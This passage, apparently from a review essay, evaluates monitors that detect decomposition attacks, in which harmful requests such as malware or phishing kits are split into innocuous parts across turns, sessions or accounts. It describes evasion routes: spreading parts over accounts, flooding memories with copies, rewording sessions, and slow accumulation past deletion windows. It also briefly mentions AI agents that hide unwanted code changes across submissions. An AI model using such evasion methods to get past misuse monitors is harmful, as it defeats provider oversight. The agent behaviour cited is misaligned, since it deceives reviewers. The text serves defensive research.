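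Someone building malware has to make the parts work together. One function may produce a file format that another can't read, and the error may appear only when the program runs. BSD could therefore overstate how much splitting a request helps with code. It could also understate the benefit, because the user can immediately run the parts a coding assistant returns and use the error messages to fix them. The benchmark's results can't show which effect is larger.

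Later work uses tasks closer to real attacks. The 2026 study of attacks spread over several accounts, also led by Davis Brown, used difficult security exercises with automatically checked solutions. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of them with an ordinary agent setup, but solved 37% to 40% when it directed GPT-5.2 agents that didn't have the full task. This is evidence that a weak model can benefit from a strong one on technical work, and it is much stronger than evidence from a multiple-choice score. But solving an exercise in a test environment is easier to verify, and may be easier to do, than building malware that works in a company's network.

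*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) similarly tests agents on harmful tasks split into harmless-looking subtasks that an agent can carry out. Its benchmark, DecompBench, measures agents' safety in realistic workflows, which BSD's questions don't include.

### Judging a conversation after every step

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2025) studies sequential monitors, which read the conversation so far after each new message, estimate the probability that the user has a harmful goal, and stop the conversation if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A monitor is supposed to stop a harmful conversation no later than the request that makes the harmful goal achievable.

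The part of their dataset, DecomposedHarm, that covers tasks for agents has 582 harmful sequences and 583 harmless ones. The harmful sequences contain three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and people checked how the tasks had been divided. This part contains only the users' messages, so it doesn't test whether an assistant would produce working code. Each sequence belongs to a single conversation. A sequential monitor of this kind starts again with each conversation, whereas BSD's buffer can follow a user across sessions.

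In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) reused these sequences with newer models. They had Gemma 4, an open model from Google, write the assistant's replies and simulate the output of its tools, then tested monitors on the resulting conversations. They also created versions with harmless requests mixed in.

| Monitor, running on Gemma 4 | AUC | Recall with at most 10% false alarms | First flag at the right time |
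|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reads only the assistant's current message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges its purpose | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the assistant's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Extracts relevant quotations, then judges those | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Context raised recall by about 17 points. The simplest of the 2025 prompts also did well, with an AUC of 0.945 and a recall of 94.4%. The idea behind sequential monitoring therefore still worked on a newer model, at least on the original group's data.

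The last column measures whether the monitor's first flag came between the assistant's first commitment to something harmful and its completion of the user's goal. Most failures were early flags, often on preparatory steps. Pramod and colleagues count these as errors because they could interrupt legitimate work, but in offline review an early flag on a real attacker would usually be welcome. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same data they used for evaluation, which inflated the timing scores. Choosing thresholds on separate data lowered Gemma's scores by about 12 points on average.

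A similar difference applies to refusals. On most models, the monitors that judge actions flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the assistant refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the assistant did nothing harmful. But a provider reviewing an account would want to know that its owner had sought harmful help.

At a base rate of one in 1,000, a monitor with 95.6% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would have a precision of just under 1%.

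A different version of the monitor performed much worse, flagging only 12% of successful jailbreaks. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested it in *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of defences for locally run models. It scored each message and added up the evidence until it reached a threshold. The result is compatible with the 2025 work, because Pratap and colleagues chose their own stopping rule and used different attacks. But it suggests that adding up scores for individual messages is a poor substitute for reading them together, which was also Anthropic's reason for summarising whole accounts.

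### The cost of rereading

A sequential monitor makes one model call per message, and each call covers the whole conversation so far. With seven messages of equal length, it processes 28 messages' worth of text (1 + 2 + … + 7), four times as much as if it processed each message once. With 500 messages, it processes 125,250 messages' worth, about 250 times as much. Providers can reduce the computation by storing and reusing some of the results for the unchanged part of the conversation, but monitoring long coding sessions this way will still take a lot of computation.

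With a fixed buffer of 30 prompts, the model would read at most 15,500 prompts' worth of text over 500 requests, about an eighth of what it would read with the full history. However, the buffer discards most of that history.

More history doesn't always help, either. When Brown and colleagues (2026) had people attack their newer monitor, it flagged requests more often as a conversation grew to a few thousand tokens, but longer conversations brought no further improvement. Related activity in other sessions continued to help. Hills and colleagues (2026) found something similar for AI agents that hide unwanted changes across several code submissions. According to Pramod and colleagues, the monitors in that experiment that only received more history missed the changes, while one that tracked how suspicion built up caught them.

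The newer monitor groups similar requests from different users and sends a group to a second model only after enough evidence of misuse has accumulated in it. This adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

Brown and colleagues also measured the false-alarm rate, which BSD omits. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best version without shared memory caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. In a test with 27,200 harmless conversations, that rate means about 400 are interrupted by mistake. Catching 85% of attacks raised the false-alarm rate to 4.3%, or about 1,170 conversations, compared with 9% for the monitor without shared memory.

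The monitor can group the parts of an attack only if they are similar enough to one another. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when a provider can't link requests to the same user, none of the ten defences they tested could stop split attacks without blocking too many ordinary requests.

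## Magnet: counting what an account has obtained

A monitor that groups similar requests can miss a program requested in parts, because the parts need not resemble each other. *Magnet*, published by Natalie Isak and Matthew Dressman in August 2026, proposes a detector that instead uses experts' lists of the components each kind of attack requires. The detector records which of those components an account has obtained.

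### How much splitting helped

Isak and Dressman first measured whether splitting a harmful request into parts works. They chose two harmful goals, a phishing kit (a fake login page and an email that leads to it) and an improvised incendiary weapon, and an expert divided each into subtasks. A model playing the attacker requested the subtasks from an assistant in one message, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. In separate sessions, the assistant received earlier results when it needed them but never the earlier conversation.

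The plan was 20 runs for each combination of nine models, two goals and three methods, or 1,080 in total. GPT-4.1 scored each run's output against a list of features, with 50% as the threshold for success. The average success rate was 18.7% for attacks made in one message, 26% for those made over several turns and 37.4% for those spread over separate sessions.

Isak and Dressman report that the 95% confidence intervals for these averages don't overlap. But a simple calculation with 360 runs per method gives intervals of about 15% to 23% for one message and 21% to 31% for several turns, which overlap slightly. The interval for separate sessions, 32% to 42%, doesn't overlap with either.

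As attackers spread out their requests, refusals made up a smaller share of the failed attacks, which suggests that splitting worked by getting past safeguards. Splitting also had a drawback for the attacker, because later sessions sometimes lacked the information they needed when an early subtask failed.

Results varied widely between models. Separate sessions brought no meaningful rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. Across all three methods, GPT-5 mini produced a login page in about 82% of its phishing runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never produced a page or an email. A different set of nine models could therefore have given a very different average.

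Only the phishing task involves code, and a login page is much simpler than ransomware. The weapon task is a request for written information, so it is closer to the biology questions in BSD than to a coding assistant's normal work.

The phishing scores also have a flaw. Two of the eight items give a point if the page or the email contains no words such as "demo" or "sample", so a run that produced nothing can earn both. GPT-5.6 Sol received each of these points in about 13 of its 60 phishing runs. Two points are too few for success, but a run that produced only an email with a link could reach four out of eight without any login page. The same scoring applied to all three methods, so the flaw casts more doubt on the success rates than on the finding that separate sessions helped.

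### An inventory for each account

A user can give any reason for a request, and a model often can't check it. Magnet therefore ignores the user's messages and reads only the assistant's outputs. For each session, a model goes through the experts' list and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). If *vⱼ* is the row of marks for session *j*, the account's inventory *V* after *m* sessions is:

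V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₘ

The logical OR sets a component to 1 in the inventory if at least one session has a 1 for it. The system flags the account when the inventory contains a set share of any one attack's components.

Suppose the experts list four components for ransomware, and an account obtains some of them over three sessions:

| | Encrypts files | Deletes backups | Sends a key to a server | Demands payment |
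|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Inventory** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **0** |

The second encryption function adds nothing, because the inventory already has that component. An unrelated session would add four zeros, which also change nothing. After the third session, the account has three of the four components, or 75%. A provider with a 75% threshold would flag the account then, while one with a 50% threshold would have flagged it after the second session.

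The reviewer receives a specific explanation, such as "three of four ransomware components", and knows what to look for in the account. A model that summarises a whole account can overlook a connection between two sessions. Magnet can't lose a component this way once the first model has marked it, but a component that the first model misses never enters the inventory.

An inventory takes little storage. With a list of 1,000 components, each account needs 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. But a reviewer needs the original outputs to check whether a flag is correct, so the provider still has to keep them.

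A company that makes backup software could legitimately obtain the same three components and trigger a false alarm. The experts can reduce such mistakes by defining components more narrowly, for instance as code that deletes every backup on a machine. But if the definition is too narrow, the model won't mark a harmful script that works slightly differently.

### Three detectors, 336 scenarios

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors. The first judges each session separately. The second judges a compressed history of all a user's sessions, made up of the 20 messages that most resemble descriptions of known attacks. All three detectors used Gemini 3.5 Flash and the same list of components.

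They report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 combines precision and recall, and is closer to the lower of the two. Session-by-session review had a precision of 96.2% and a recall of 44.6%. The ordinary average of these is 70.4%, but F1 is 61.0% because the detector missed more than half of the attacks.

The counts in the last two columns are based on a test with 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios, which fits the published percentages. Magnet's precision follows from its recall and F1.

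| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks found | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Session by session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Both detectors that combine sessions found at least 46 more attacks than session-by-session review and raised three or four more false alarms, which is good evidence for combining information across sessions. The evidence that an inventory is better than a compressed history is much weaker. Magnet, which keeps an inventory, found only five more of the 168 attacks than the compressed-history detector and raised one fewer false alarm. Their recall differs by about 3 points, and each recall figure has a standard error of more than 3 points.

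The way Isak and Dressman labelled the scenarios may also have favoured Magnet. They counted an attack as successful if it had produced enough of the listed features, which is nearly the same test Magnet uses when it flags accounts that have obtained enough listed components. They labelled failed attacks as harmless, so a detector that recognised a user's failed attempt to build a phishing kit was marked as raising a false alarm, although a provider would want to know about that user.

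### Repeated messages and harmless sessions

An attacker might try to push useful evidence out of a compressed history by filling it with copies of one message. To test this, Isak and Dressman took 100 attacks, copied the messages from one session of each, and measured recall again:

| Copies | Compressed history | Magnet |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
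| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

With 15 copies, the compressed history did nine points better than Magnet, but its performance fell sharply with 20. The drop is consistent with the size of its memory, since 20 copies of the highest-scoring message would fill all 20 places.

The compressed history also started at only 59%, compared with 72% in the main test. Isak and Dressman don't explain this 13-point difference, which is almost as large as the 16-point fall from 1 copy to 25.

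Magnet's drop in recall from 73% to 62% is also odd. The inventory combines marks with a logical OR, so copies can't remove a component, and recall shouldn't fall at all if the marks stay the same. The model may mark the same outputs differently on different occasions, or it may overlook components when copied messages make a session longer.

Isak and Dressman also surrounded the attacks with harmless sessions. They claim in their introduction that these sessions make the compressed history less accurate, but they report in their results that the detectors were "relatively invariant" to them. The results are based on measurement, so they are the better guide, and they give no reason to prefer Magnet for accounts with a lot of ordinary activity.

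### A memory that merges duplicates

The compressed history is a simplified version of a design from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), which tested it on a new benchmark, CSTM-Bench. The benchmark's agents have narrow jobs, such as customer support or code review. A message enters the memory if it differs enough from what the agent's job normally involves. When all 50 places are full, the system merges similar entries, giving some protection to those that differ most from the job.

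Copies of one message would therefore merge and leave room for other evidence. Isak and Dressman don't describe merging in their 20-message version. Their test shows that a memory without merging can fail when someone floods it, but it doesn't show that Azarafrooz's would fail.

Azarafrooz's test used 26 attack histories and 28 harmless ones. Half of the harmless histories were ordinary, and half were structured like attacks, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each history in three ways. Another model then reworded the attack sessions that had looked suspicious on their own, keeping details such as file paths and web addresses. Azarafrooz repeated the test with the reworded sessions.

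| What Claude read | Original attacks found | Reworded attacks found | False alarms, ordinary histories | False alarms, attack-like histories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All the user's messages | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50-message memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Giving the model every message didn't solve the problem, even though the longest history filled only about 15% of its context window. After the rewording, the model caught six attacks when it read the sessions separately that it missed when it read the whole history. Most of each history now looked like authorised work, which apparently outweighed the few sessions that didn't. A provider that stopped reviewing individual sessions and only reviewed the whole account at once could therefore miss some attacks it now catches.

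Azarafrooz warns that such small samples show only the general direction of the results. Even the gap between 19 and 13 reworded attacks could be due to chance. The attacks are also synthetic, and Azarafrooz did not refine the prompts. Anthropic made both the model that judged the histories and the one that reworded the attacks.

The rewording test supports part of the argument for Magnet. Rephrasing the requests was enough to fool all three readers some of the time. Magnet doesn't read the requests, so its marks should stay the same if the assistant produces the same code. Isak and Dressman didn't run Magnet on CSTM-Bench, however, so this advantage is untested.

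The memory may also be harder to use with a general coding assistant. A request to read a file of passwords stands out with a customer-support agent, which has no reason to read one. But a programmer might ask for almost anything, and some requests that are unusual for a web designer are routine for a security engineer. Magnet can be used without information about the user's job, though it does require information about the attack.

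### Honest accounts that collect components

Magnet raised false alarms on six of 168 harmless scenarios, a rate of about 3.6%. With so few cases, the true rate for similar scenarios could plausibly be between 2% and 8%.

Even a 3.6% false-positive rate would be far too high for a detector that covers every customer, because misuse is rare. If one account in 10,000 were misusing the service, a provider with a million accounts would have 100 offenders. Magnet would flag 75 of them and about 35,700 honest customers, so only about 0.2% of its flags would be correct.

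For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0075%. To be reasonably confident that the rate was that low, a provider would need to test Magnet on about 40,000 harmless accounts and get no false alarms.

A provider could limit Magnet to accounts it already suspects. If one in 100 of those were misusing the service, about 17.5% of the flags would be correct, and reviewers could manage the workload. But Magnet is meant to find users whose requests have all looked ordinary, and those users might never come under suspicion.

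The harmless scenarios were also unlike a coding assistant's traffic. Apart from the failed attacks, they came from *WildChat*, a public collection of conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered by offering free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. In a sample of its English conversations, 61.9% began with a request for writing or similar assistance, and only 6.7% with a request about coding. At that rate, even if all 168 harmless scenarios had come from this collection, only about 11 would have concerned code.

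Security professionals would be a much harder test. Companies hire specialists to send their employees fake phishing emails as training. These specialists legitimately need a login page, an email and a link between them, so their inventory would contain the complete kit. Isak and Dressman suggest that providers combine the inventory with separate signals about the user's intent and trustworthiness. Verified access could supply one such signal.

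In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of harmless examples can make detection look easy. They recreated 24 real attack campaigns as series of harmless-looking requests. When they compared these with single, unconnected harmless sessions, they found the two kinds of data "almost trivially separable". They then generated harmless series of similar length, style and output size.

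On the matched data, Mehta and colleagues trained detectors that look for connections between a user's sessions, which reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.96. These scores may still be too high because the attack records came from agents running tools in a sandbox, while a model invented the harmless records. A detector could therefore have learned to recognise invented records. The same concern applies to Magnet's test, which used old ChatGPT conversations to represent honest users of 2026 agents. In CSTM-Bench, too, the 50-message memory raised no false alarms on ordinary histories but raised three on the 14 harmless histories that resembled attacks.

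An inventory that never drops old entries also becomes less reliable as honest accounts get older. Suppose an honest developer has an independent 5% chance each month of obtaining each of the four ransomware components for legitimate reasons. After one month, the developer has about a 0.05% chance of having at least three. After a year, the chance for each component is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²), and the chance of having at least three is about 25%. Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attacks, which tests whether Magnet still finds the attacks, but not whether a year of honest work would trigger a flag.

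A provider could delete marks after 90 days, for example. That would protect long-standing customers, but it would also let attackers obtain a program so slowly that the marks for the early components were deleted before they obtained the last ones. Raising the threshold has a similar drawback, because many attackers never obtain every component from one assistant. Isak and Dressman describe the threshold as adjustable but don't report which value they used or how other values would have changed the results.

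### Attacks missing from the list

Magnet can find only attacks whose components someone has listed. Isak and Dressman compare it to signature-based detection, in which security software looks for known patterns, and acknowledge that it won't recognise new kinds of attack by itself. They suggest that future systems could propose new lists automatically.

Even a listed attack can be hard to recognise if an attacker divides the work differently from the experts. The test provides little evidence about this, because Isak and Dressman used an expert's division of both attacks and gave the detectors a list of the components such attacks require. They also weighted every feature equally when scoring the attacks, although some parts of a program are much harder to obtain or more revealing than others.

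The tests covered only attackers who use a single account and don't adapt to the detector. If someone spread the three sessions in the ransomware example over three accounts, no inventory would contain more than two components, too few to reach a 75% threshold. The inventory also omits components that the user writes without the assistant.

The experiments also left out assistants that remember earlier sessions. Isak and Dressman expect such memory to help the provider, by giving it one place to look for accumulated components, but also to help people misusing the assistant, by carrying harmful work from one session to the next.

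Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, use a method that doesn't require a list of components. They trained a small model to search past requests for those that might serve the same goal as a new one, even if the topics differ. A second model then reads the new request and the ones found, and judges what the user is trying to do.

Giving the judge more related requests improved its judgements. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as the judge, recall rose from 49.5% with one earlier request to 76.5% with five, while precision fell only from 92.9% to 91.2%. These figures are close to Magnet's, but the tests used different data, so they don't show which method is better. The small search model was trained on examples of split tasks, so it might do worse on requests that attackers divided in other ways.

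Liao and colleagues then hid the related requests among 50,000 real ones from WildChat. The top search result still belonged to the same task 95.7% of the time. When they added similar-looking requests from different tasks, this fell to 77.2%. In the hardest version, the five search models they compared were right only 51% to 62% of the time for requests that belonged to harmful tasks. Requests that resembled parts of an attack were therefore harder to filter out than unrelated chat. A coding assistant's traffic contains many such requests, and Liao and colleagues warn that their system could combine unrelated ones into a harmful task that no user intended.
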